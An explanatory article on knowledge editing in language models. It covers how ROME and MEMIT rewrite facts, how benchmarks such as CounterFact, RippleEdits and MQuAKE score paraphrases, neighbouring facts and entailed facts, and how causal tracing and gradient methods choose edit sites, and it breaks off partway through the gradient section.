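# Do transcoder circuits pick better places to edit a fact? Evidence on paraphrases, neighbouring facts and entailed facts

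## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a particular fact that a language model has learned, without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and a large one reproduces many facts as a by-product. For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Some of the facts a model learns are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that alter only a small part of the network, and each method needs a way to choose that part.

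Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The fact above is (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and an edit request changes the object to give (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and tests its method on thousands of other deliberately false facts, because a model starts out giving such facts a low probability. If the model already gave the new fact a high probability, the edit would look more successful than it was.

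### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. "Eiffel Tower" is more than one token. Its final token, called the last subject token, is important below because it is the first position where the model has access to the whole name.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that appears in many editing experiments, has 48 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at one token can draw on the vectors at earlier tokens. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) processes every token position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

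$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that, because it is a sum, we can always break the vector at any layer down into the contributions of all the earlier parts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token of the prompt into probabilities for the next token.

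Information about the Eiffel Tower has to move from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Paris". Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLP layers in the middle of the network add properties of the subject to the residual stream at the last subject token, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant ones to the end of the prompt. Their hypothesis drew on an earlier idea about what MLP layers do.

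### The MLP layer as a memory

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that they work like a memory of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, one can write the layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the input vector and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first weight matrix, and it responds when the input matches some pattern. The strength of the response then determines how much of the paired value $v_i$, from the second matrix, goes into the output.

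Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text about television shows for one key in the top layer. The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word a value favoured most matched the next word in its key's top example up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but in the lower layers the agreement was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's favoured word differed from the favoured word of every memory in it. A fact such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) therefore probably doesn't occupy just one key and one value.

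The memory view has held up fairly well as a working assumption. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still cites the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLP layers store facts. But the view may not apply equally to every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention than in the MLP layers.

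### ROME, step by step

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, also views an MLP layer as a memory. It treats the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as a single store that maps many keys to many values, instead of considering each neuron separately. Here "key" means the whole vector of hidden activations that enters $W$, whereas before it meant one row of the first matrix. Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome takes three steps.

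The first step is to compute a key for the subject. This means running the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and recording the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token in the chosen layer. The key $k_*$ is the average of these vectors. The texts begin differently because the vector depends somewhat on what comes before the name. With 20 such texts, ROME scored 89.2 overall on GPT-2 XL, compared with 86.1 using the bare name.

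The next step is to find the value, a vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Rome" if it replaced the MLP layer's output at the last subject token. An optimiser searches for $v_*$ in at most 20 steps, with the model's weights frozen. A penalty term discourages any $v_*$ that changes how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

What remains is to write the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise disturbs the old keys and values as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. This problem has an exact solution:

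$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is called "rank-one". $C$ is the uncentred covariance of ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model over Wikipedia articles.

The role of $C$ becomes clearer if one asks what the edit does to some other key $k$, say the key for the Louvre. Multiplying out gives

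$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction equals 1 when $k$ is the Eiffel Tower's own key, so the Eiffel Tower receives the full correction. If the Louvre's key gives 0.3, the Louvre receives 30% of the same correction towards Rome. Weighting by $C^{-1}$ discounts the directions in which ordinary keys vary most, so a similarity shared by much of Wikipedia adds little to the fraction. The choice of layer could affect leakage through this fraction, because the keys for two Paris landmarks may overlap heavily at one layer and hardly at all at another.

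The method worked well on the running example. Given the start of a sentence about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited GPT-J (6 billion parameters) continued it with a train journey to "Rome Centrale", although the edit hadn't involved Berlin or trains.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME writes one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends this to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a change to the residual stream at the last subject token that produces the new answer. It finds this change at the last layer of a chosen range, which for GPT-J is layers 3 to 8. It then spreads the change across the six MLP layers, from the bottom up. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer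 8 supplies the remainder. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer, because each edit alters the inputs to the layers above it.

Within each layer the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, $R$ holds the differences between the desired and current outputs, and $C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary keys times a constant that sets how strongly to protect old memories. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective but differ in how strictly they enforce the new fact. ROME requires the new key to map exactly to the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which gives it a closed formula for a whole batch of facts. ROME had to make its edits one after another, and after 10,000 edits to GPT-J the model gave the new answer for 21.0% of the facts, compared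 with 96.7% with MEMIT.

### Where to edit, and how

Each of these methods involves two separate choices, the edit site and the update rule. The edit site is the layers, components or features, and the token position, at which the change is made. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits the second MLP matrix at layer 18 and takes the key at the last subject token. The update rule is the procedure that computes the change once the site is fixed, which for ROME is the three steps above. Those steps are not specific to layer 18 and can be run at other layers. Meng and colleagues ran them at every combination of layer and token.

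Recent papers make the same distinction between where to edit and how. *KLOD* (2026) describes methods like ROME as addressing where the knowledge is stored and how to apply the update. It then takes the editable parameters as given and works only on the training objective. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) further divides the "how" into constructing a target hidden state and using it to update the parameters.

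Comparisons between complete methods usually change both the edit site and the update rule, so they are weak evidence about sites. The fine-tuning baseline in the ROME paper, which adjusts an MLP matrix by ordinary gradient descent, edits layer 1 of GPT-2 XL because that layer worked best for fine-tuning. ROME edits layer 18. If ROME performs better, the reason could be the layer or the update rule. MEMIT's advantage over ROME is ambiguous in the same way, because MEMIT edits six layers with a batch formula, while ROME edits one layer with a sequence of single edits.

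Meng and colleagues also edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing attention weights at layer 33. That model reproduced the new sentence when prompted with it, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it described a symbol of France. The ROME-edited model described the tower as the symbol of Rome. They took this contrast as support for the view that MLP layers hold the fact while late attention only selects the word. They may well be right, but the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning and the MLP edit used the rank-one formula, so the experiment changed both the editing method and the location of the edit.

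### Changing weights, changing activations

ROME and MEMIT change the weights, so the edit is permanent and the model afterwards runs as before. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a correction, called a steering vector, to the activations, the vectors that the model computes while it runs. A steering vector takes little compute and is easy to remove, but, as *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes, it acts on every input unless something restricts it. A vector that pushes the model towards answering "Rome" would also do so when the question is about the Louvre. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) therefore combines its steering method with a detector that checks whether a prompt falls within the scope of the edit, and the model runs unchanged outside that scope.

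The two kinds of edit are closely related. ROME's search for $v_*$ is an activation edit, since it substitutes a vector while the weights stay fixed, and the last step turns the result into a weight change. The finished edit also behaves like a conditional steering vector, adding the direction $\Lambda$ at a strength that depends on how well the current key matches the Eiffel Tower's. *Scalpel and Brush* makes a similar observation about single neurons, whose output weights are fixed directions that the network adds in proportion to the neuron's activation. Still, a good place to steer is not necessarily a good place to rewrite weights. When steering relies on an external detector, low leakage may reflect the detector more than the site.

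### What a good edit has to do

An edited model should at least answer "Rome" to the prompt used for the edit. This is the easiest requirement to meet, and the model must meet three others to show that its knowledge of the fact has changed and that it hasn't just memorised a sentence.

The edit should still hold when the prompt is worded differently. For example, the edited model should complete "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" with "Rome", even though this prompt shares little with the original sentence beyond the tower's name.

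The edit should also leave neighbouring facts alone, so the model must still place the Louvre in Paris. An editor can pass the first test by making "Rome" more likely everywhere, and testing neighbours such as the Louvre exposes this.

The facts that follow from the edit should change too. If the edit puts the tower in Rome, the model should also put it in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and argued that an edit that leaves them out is incomplete.

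The usual statement of the editing problem covers the third demand poorly. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) writes the general objective with one loss for enforcing the edit and another for preserving other knowledge. Neither loss includes the entailed fact that the tower is now in Italy. ROME's equations likewise contain a key for the tower and a value that yields "Rome", and whether "Italy" follows depends on what the later layers do with that value. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

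### Does finding the fact help?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing scores did not indicate which MLP layer was best to edit. Causal tracing, which ROME used to choose its layer, scores internal states by how far restoring them recovers the right answer. The finding went against an assumption the paper called reasonable, that knowing which part of the network produces "Paris" should help in replacing it.

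Causal tracing may have failed to identify better places to edit because later layers receive the sum of earlier layers' outputs through the residual stream. A push towards "Rome" may therefore work about equally well from several places, whichever layer first supplied "Paris". Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, knowing exactly where the model computes a fact would be little help in choosing among those layers. But causal tracing gives only one score per layer and token. Transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers, break the computation into much smaller pieces, and that detail might lead to better edits, particularly on the neighbouring fact about the Louvre and the entailed fact about Italy.

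## How success on paraphrases, neighbouring facts and entailed facts is scored

The simplest way to compare two edit sites is to make the same edit at each and give both edited models the same test prompts. Rewrite success is scored on the original edit prompt, paraphrase success on other wordings of it, and specificity on facts that should not change. Entailed facts have no agreed score, and the benchmarks RippleEdits, MQuAKE and KnowEdit each test them differently.

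Papers use different names for mostly the same measures. Meng and colleagues call rewrite success "efficacy", while *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "reliability". Paraphrase success is also called "generalization", and specificity is also called "locality". The choice of test prompts and the rule for scoring the model's output can change a result.

### CounterFact: same relation, same object, another subject

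Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, to test ROME. It has 21,919 records, each with one edit, two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, using the edit prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".

One of its paraphrase prompts is "Gazi University is headquartered in". The paraphrases come from a pool of hand-written templates for the relation, so only the words around the name change. In the data that Hase and colleagues describe, each paraphrase also follows some unrelated text, which should not affect the answer.

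The neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and the true object but change the subject. Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, which gave prompts such as "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in". For the Eiffel Tower, the same kind of search gives the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Meng and colleagues preferred these neighbours to random facts because the model probably represents them with vectors similar to the original subject's, so an edit is more likely to leak to them.

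CounterFact also has prompts that depend on the new fact without asking for it. For an edit that moves Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow, one such prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including". The edited model continues the prompt freely, and a consistency score compares the words in its text with those in Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. Using words common in articles about Glasgow subjects raises the score, but the score doesn't check whether any particular entailed fact is right.

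### zsRE: unrelated questions

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as a reading-comprehension dataset. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, attached crowd-sourced questions to each relation, so that a system could extract facts from a text by answering questions about it. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) adopted it for editing because it already contained human-written paraphrases of the questions. That paper's new split has 244,173 training and 27,644 validation instances, counting all the paraphrases. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records.

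One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the paraphrase "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" The answer, 1958, is true, whereas CounterFact's new answers are all false. Cohen and colleagues describe the paraphrases as human-generated, but *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) attributes them to back-translation (machine translation into another language and back). Yao and colleagues object that back-translated paraphrases often change only minor wording.

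The locality question in the Panzer record is "When did the wave hill walk off end", about a strike in Australia. The question has a different subject, relation and answer from the edit. According to Yao and colleagues, zsRE's locality questions come from Natural Questions, a separate question-answering dataset.

Such questions detect very little leakage. In Meng and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by each of seven methods. One of those methods, unconstrained fine-tuning, cut the neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 78.1% to 40.4%. Editing at a given site could therefore badly corrupt the model's answers about the Louvre and still get a good specificity score on zsRE.

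### WikiFactDiff: real changes and similar subjects

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) took the edits in *WikiFactDiff* from real changes in the world. They compared Wikidata on 4 January 2021 with Wikidata on 27 February 2023 and extracted 327,688 updates, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's move from Juventus to Al-Nassr. Most add new facts or entities. For testing existing editors, they made a subset of 10,412 updates in which one object replaces another.

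The paraphrase prompts are four alternative sentences that stop before the answer, such as "France's official capital is". ChatGPT wrote the underlying sentences, and the dataset keeps the five most frequent templates for each relation. This filter removes wording that suits only some subjects, such as a template beginning "Danish actress".

CounterFact's way of choosing neighbours doesn't work for WikiFactDiff, because many of its objects are numbers or dates. Hardly any other city has exactly the same population as Seattle, for example. WikiFactDiff instead looks for similar subjects and lets the object differ. It represents each entity by its Wikidata facts, giving more weight to rarer ones, and ranks other entities by how similar their facts are. The ten most similar entities that have a fact with the same relation become the neighbours.

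The specificity measure is called bleedover:

$$\text{bleedover} = -\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(c',\,o')\in N}\min\big(P^*[o'\mid c']-P[o'\mid c'],\;0\big)$$

$N$ is the set of neighbouring facts, $c'$ is a neighbour's prompt and $o'$ is its correct answer. $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. If the correct answer's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.24, the neighbour contributes 0.06. If it rises, the neighbour contributes nothing, so a gain on one neighbour can't offset a loss on another. On GPT-J, ROME's bleedover was 0.6 percentage points on the nearest neighbours and 0.0 on random facts, compared with 5.6 and 3.3 for fine-tuning. Bleedover also grew with the neighbour's popularity and its similarity to the edited subject.

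### Three ways to score an answer

Under the most lenient convention, which Meng and colleagues use on CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A paraphrase prompt about the Eiffel Tower counts as a success if "Rome" is now more probable than "Paris", even if the model's most probable answer is "London". A neighbourhood prompt about the Louvre counts as a success if "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome". Even before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability in 22.2% of records, and gave the true answer a higher probability on only 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts. These figures, rather than 0% and 100%, are the baselines for an edited model.

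The overall score in the ROME paper is the harmonic mean of the success rates on edit prompts, paraphrases and neighbours, so one low rate pulls it down sharply. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL scored 100.0 on edit prompts, 87.9 on paraphrases and 40.4 on neighbours. The ordinary average of these is 76.1, but the overall score was 65.1. ROME scored 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4 on the same three measures, which gave it an overall score of 89.2.

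A stricter convention requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. Yao and colleagues define rewrite and paraphrase success as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{1}\big\{\operatorname{argmax}_y\, P^*(y\mid x) = y_e\big\}$$

The success score is the share of prompts $x$ on which the edited model's most probable answer is the new answer $y_e$. The locality score is the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the edited model gives the same answer as before. That answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model that wrongly placed the Louvre in Lyon before the edit passes if it still does so afterwards.

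The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference. For ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact, Meng and colleagues compared the two probabilities and reported 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours. Yao and colleagues used the top-choice rules and reported a lower score on paraphrases (86.6%) and a higher one on neighbours (93.6%). Both used the same settings, so the scoring rule probably explains much of the gap.

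The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure. Ammar Khodja and colleagues scored the same edits by how often the new answer became more probable than the old one and by the average gap between their probabilities. On paraphrases, fine-tuning had a higher success rate than ROME, 99.5% to 98.0%, but a smaller average gap, 45.7 points to 59.5. When nearly every edit passes, the success rate does little to show which edits are stronger. Comparisons of edit sites have the same problem if several sites score close to 100%.

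Hase and colleagues avoid the pass mark altogether by normalising the probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p^*$ its probability afterwards. The rewrite score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}$$

If "Rome" rises from 0.02 to 0.90 on the edit prompt, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score averages the same formula over the available paraphrases. If "Rome" reaches only 0.50 on a paraphrase, that paraphrase scores 0.48/0.98, or about 0.49, although the most lenient rule could count it as a full success.

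For neighbours, the score falls as the new answer's probability moves in either direction:

$$\text{neighbourhood score} = 1 - \frac{|p^* - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the furthest the probability could have moved from $p$. If "Rome" rises from 0.02 to 0.10 on the Louvre prompt, the score is 1 − 0.08/0.98, or about 0.92.

This formula only tracks the new answer, so it misses other kinds of damage. Suppose the model, before the edit, assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Paris" and 0.02 to "Rome" on the Louvre prompt. The table shows how each rule would score three possible results.

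| Louvre prompt after the edit | "Paris" ahead of "Rome"? | Same top answer? | Neighbourhood score | Fall in "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.72, Rome 0.10 | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Paris 0.30, London 0.52, Rome 0.02 | Yes | No | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Paris 0.40, Rome 0.45 | No | No | 0.56 | 0.40 |

In the middle row, the model has lost the fact about the Louvre, but the normalised score is perfect because the edit hasn't changed how strongly the model predicts "Rome". The normalised scores are still the most informative of the three for comparing edit sites because they show small differences in leakage. They work best alongside a measure of the correct answer, such as bleedover.

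### RippleEdits: where the change should spread and where it should stop

None of these scores covers ripple effects. RippleEdits, the benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, tests facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object, using six criteria. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, they look like this:

| Criterion | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
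| Compositionality I | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |
| Compositionality II | Which city is the restaurant Le Jules Verne's tower in? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Which city is La dame de fer in? | Rome |
| Preservation | Who else designed the Eiffel Tower? | The original designers |
| Relation specificity | When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1889 |

Four criteria test whether the change spreads. Logical generalization applies rules that hold between relations. For example, location is transitive, so if the tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the tower is in Italy. Compositionality I combines the edited fact with a fact about the new object, such as which river runs through Rome. Compositionality II reaches the edited fact from a different subject, such as a restaurant inside the tower. Subject aliasing uses another name for the subject.

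Preservation and relation specificity test whether an edit leaves alone the facts it shouldn't change. Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects. The tower is in just one city, so the example in the table assumes a different edit, which adds a new designer and should leave the earlier designers in place. Relation specificity checks other properties of the same subject, such as the opening date. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject, so they wouldn't show whether an edit also changed when the tower opened. RippleEdits has no neighbouring subjects and no ordinary paraphrases of the edit, and Cohen and colleagues intend it as a complement to datasets like CounterFact.

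The abstract of the RippleEdits paper gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the counts in its data section add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 are false edits to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 are false edits to facts about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test queries on average. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and the answer counts as correct if any accepted name for the target appears in them.

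A model can't infer that the tower is now beside the Tiber if it never knew which river runs through Rome. Cohen and colleagues therefore test the model before the edit and keep only the queries whose underlying facts it already gets right. For GPT-J, this left 33% of the queries about recent facts and 76% of those about popular subjects. They also discard edits that fail on the edited fact. This filter complicates a comparison of edit sites, because edits may fail on different facts at different sites. A fairer comparison would use only the edits that succeed at every site and report the failure rates separately.

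The later paper *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the released data calls preservation "forgetfulness", and it merges the two compositionality tests into one "reasoning" score. It also raises the concern that a query may rest on an intermediate fact from Wikidata that the model doesn't share. For example, if the edit changes where someone studied and the query asks for the university's city, a model that places the university in another city can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong. The paper's remedies include dropping such queries, substituting the model's own belief, and stating the missing fact in the prompt.

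*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises RippleEdits results with two rates. The positive ripple rate measures what share of the facts that should change take their new values. The negative ripple rate measures what share of the facts that should stay the same were right before the edit and wrong afterwards. A good edit has a high positive rate and a low negative one.

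### MQuAKE: questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests entailed facts through longer chains. It links two to four Wikidata facts so that the object of one is the subject of the next. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of a question about each whole chain. One question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, to Pixar, to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator. His employer in the chain is the University of Glasgow, and a second edit moves its headquarters to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing.

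The counterfactual part has 9,218 instances with up to four edits each, and 3,755 of them need only one. A second part has 1,868 instances based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains for which GPT-J could recall each unedited fact separately. Other models may not recall all of these facts. Before editing, Vicuna-7B could recall every separate fact for only 62.4% of the instances.

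An instance counts as correct if the model answers any of the three versions correctly. This is generous, since a model with an independent one-in-three chance on each version would score about 70%. Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the questions about the original facts correctly, even though it could recall every step separately. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report the share of edited facts that the model recalls, and the share of instances for which it recalls every step separately. These help distinguish an edit that failed from one that succeeded but didn't carry over to the longer question.

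*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates two-step questions by the position of the edited fact. The edited fact is the first step in 240 instances and the second in 359, corresponding to Compositionality I and II. The paper scores the edited step, the unedited step and the full question separately. This position could matter for edits made at the last subject token, because the question usually doesn't contain the edited subject's name when the edited fact is the second step.

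### KnowEdit: the portability score

Yao and colleagues introduced portability, which tests whether a model can use an edited fact to answer related questions. They added questions to zsRE that replace the subject with an alias, reverse the relation or require one further step of reasoning. In the last kind, for example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student. The score is the share of questions for which the correct answer is the model's top choice.

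KnowEdit, the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), combines six datasets and reports portability for three of them: recent Wikidata facts (1,266 test cases), a version of zsRE (1,230) and counterfactual edits (885). The other three cover invented biographical details (1,392), sentiment (800) and private information (80). The recent and counterfactual sets both come from the work of Cohen and colleagues, so agreement between KnowEdit and RippleEdits is not independent confirmation.

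In KnowEdit, portability covers aliases, reasoning with the changed fact, and logical generalization, which includes reversed relations. Locality measures whether the model keeps its original answers about the other objects and properties of the edited subject. The benchmark merges rewrite and paraphrase success into one "edit success" score, so a high score doesn't show how much of the success comes from the paraphrases.

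A combined portability score can mislead in a similar way. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, the model answered 73.0% of the alias questions correctly but only 1.3% of those that needed another reasoning step. An average of the two would suggest moderate success on entailed facts, although the model could do little more than apply the edited fact to another name for the same subject.

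## How causal tracing, gradients and transcoder circuits each choose an edit site

To choose where to edit the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, causal tracing corrupts the subject's name and checks which internal states, when restored, bring back the answer "Paris". Gradient methods calculate how strongly the answer depends on each layer or neuron. Transcoder methods re-express the MLP layers in smaller units and trace how those units lead to the answer.

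### Causal tracing: damage the name, restore one state

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". In the clean run, they leave the prompt unchanged and save the vector at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that represent them before the first layer). The model then has little information about which landmark the prompt names, so the probability of "Paris" falls.

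The last run has the same noise, with one repair. At a single token $i$ and layer $l$, they replace the damaged vector with the clean one, $h_i^{(l)}$, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual. If "Paris" recovers, the restored vector must have contained information that the model needed. The score for that vector is its indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

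Here $o$ is the correct answer, $P_*$ is its probability in the corrupted run, and the first term is its probability after the repair. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.40 after the repair. The noise lowered the probability by 0.50, and restoring this one vector raised it by 0.30.

Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the model's token embeddings and repeated each run with ten noise samples. Much weaker noise barely lowered the probability of the answer, which left too little to recover.

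They then averaged the scores over 1,000 facts for which GPT-2 XL already gave the correct answer. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector raised it most in two areas. One was the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last subject token, where the average gain peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15.

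A restored vector contains everything that attention and the MLP layers have added so far, so this result doesn't show which of them matters. To separate them, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. This fits their hypothesis that the middle MLP layers supply properties of the subject.

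### How an average became a default

Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 for ROME because it is near the centre of the MLP effect. But the MLP scores come from windows of ten layers, so they support a general region and can't distinguish layer 18 from layer 16 or 20.

There are also exceptions to the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the vectors at "Windows" were decisive and those at the end of the name were not, and the same was true of "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". ROME would still make both edits at the last subject token.

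Later work often reuses a layer range without tracing each fact. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared their transcoder-based editor with MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They ran both baselines with recommended settings and edited layers 4 to 8 in all three models, although the models have 26, 32 and 36 layers. A transcoder method that beats MEMIT in such a comparison has beaten a default range of early layers, and causal tracing might have found a better range for those models or facts.

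Causal tracing is also limited as a guide to editing because it measures how the model recalls "Paris", not how an edit could make it answer "Rome". It scores activations, whereas ROME and MEMIT change weights. A vector at layer 15 can score highly because it holds information that layers 5 to 14 put there.

### Gradients of activations: knowledge neurons

A gradient is a list of derivatives. Each one is the rate at which an output, such as the probability of "Paris", changes as one number inside the model changes. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all its weights and activations. Causal tracing needs a separate run for every state it restores, so gradients take much less compute.

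A common way to score an activation is to multiply it by its gradient. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its gradient is 0.1, the score is 0.2, which estimates how much the output would fall if the activation were set to zero. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly as the activation goes from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over many points between the two values.

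The knowledge neurons method of Dai and colleagues (2022) uses gradient-based scores to find individual neurons associated with a fact. As Meng and colleagues describe it, a coarse stage reduces the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer to about 1,000, and a finer stage leaves about ten or fewer. The method then edits those neurons' rows in the second MLP matrix by adding scaled embedding vectors. In key-value terms, it finds the keys that respond to the Eiffel Tower and changes their values.

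Meng and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to whole hidden states, using the same example facts as for causal tracing. The resulting maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers, so the researchers concluded that causal tracing was more informative. That may be true for understanding recall, but they judged the maps by how clear the patterns were, and a scattered map could still identify good places to edit.

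### Gradients of weights: SaLEM and Layer Gradient Analysis

An editor that changes weights can also take a gradient with respect to those weights, usually the gradient of the loss for an answer. This loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. A large gradient at a layer means that small changes to its weights would have a large effect on that answer.

SaLEM, the Salient Layers Editing Model of Mishra, Soliman and colleagues (2024), chooses a layer in this way. According to Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, it considers only the gradient for the new answer. Their own method, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), combines the gradients for the old and new answers:

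$$L^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i g_{L,i}^{T}\, g'_{L,i}$$

For edit request $i$, $g_{L,i}$ is the gradient of the old answer's loss with respect to the weights of MLP layer $L$, and $g'_{L,i}$ is the same for the new answer. Both come from the unedited model. The method multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, sums the products over all entries and requests, and picks the layer with the highest total.

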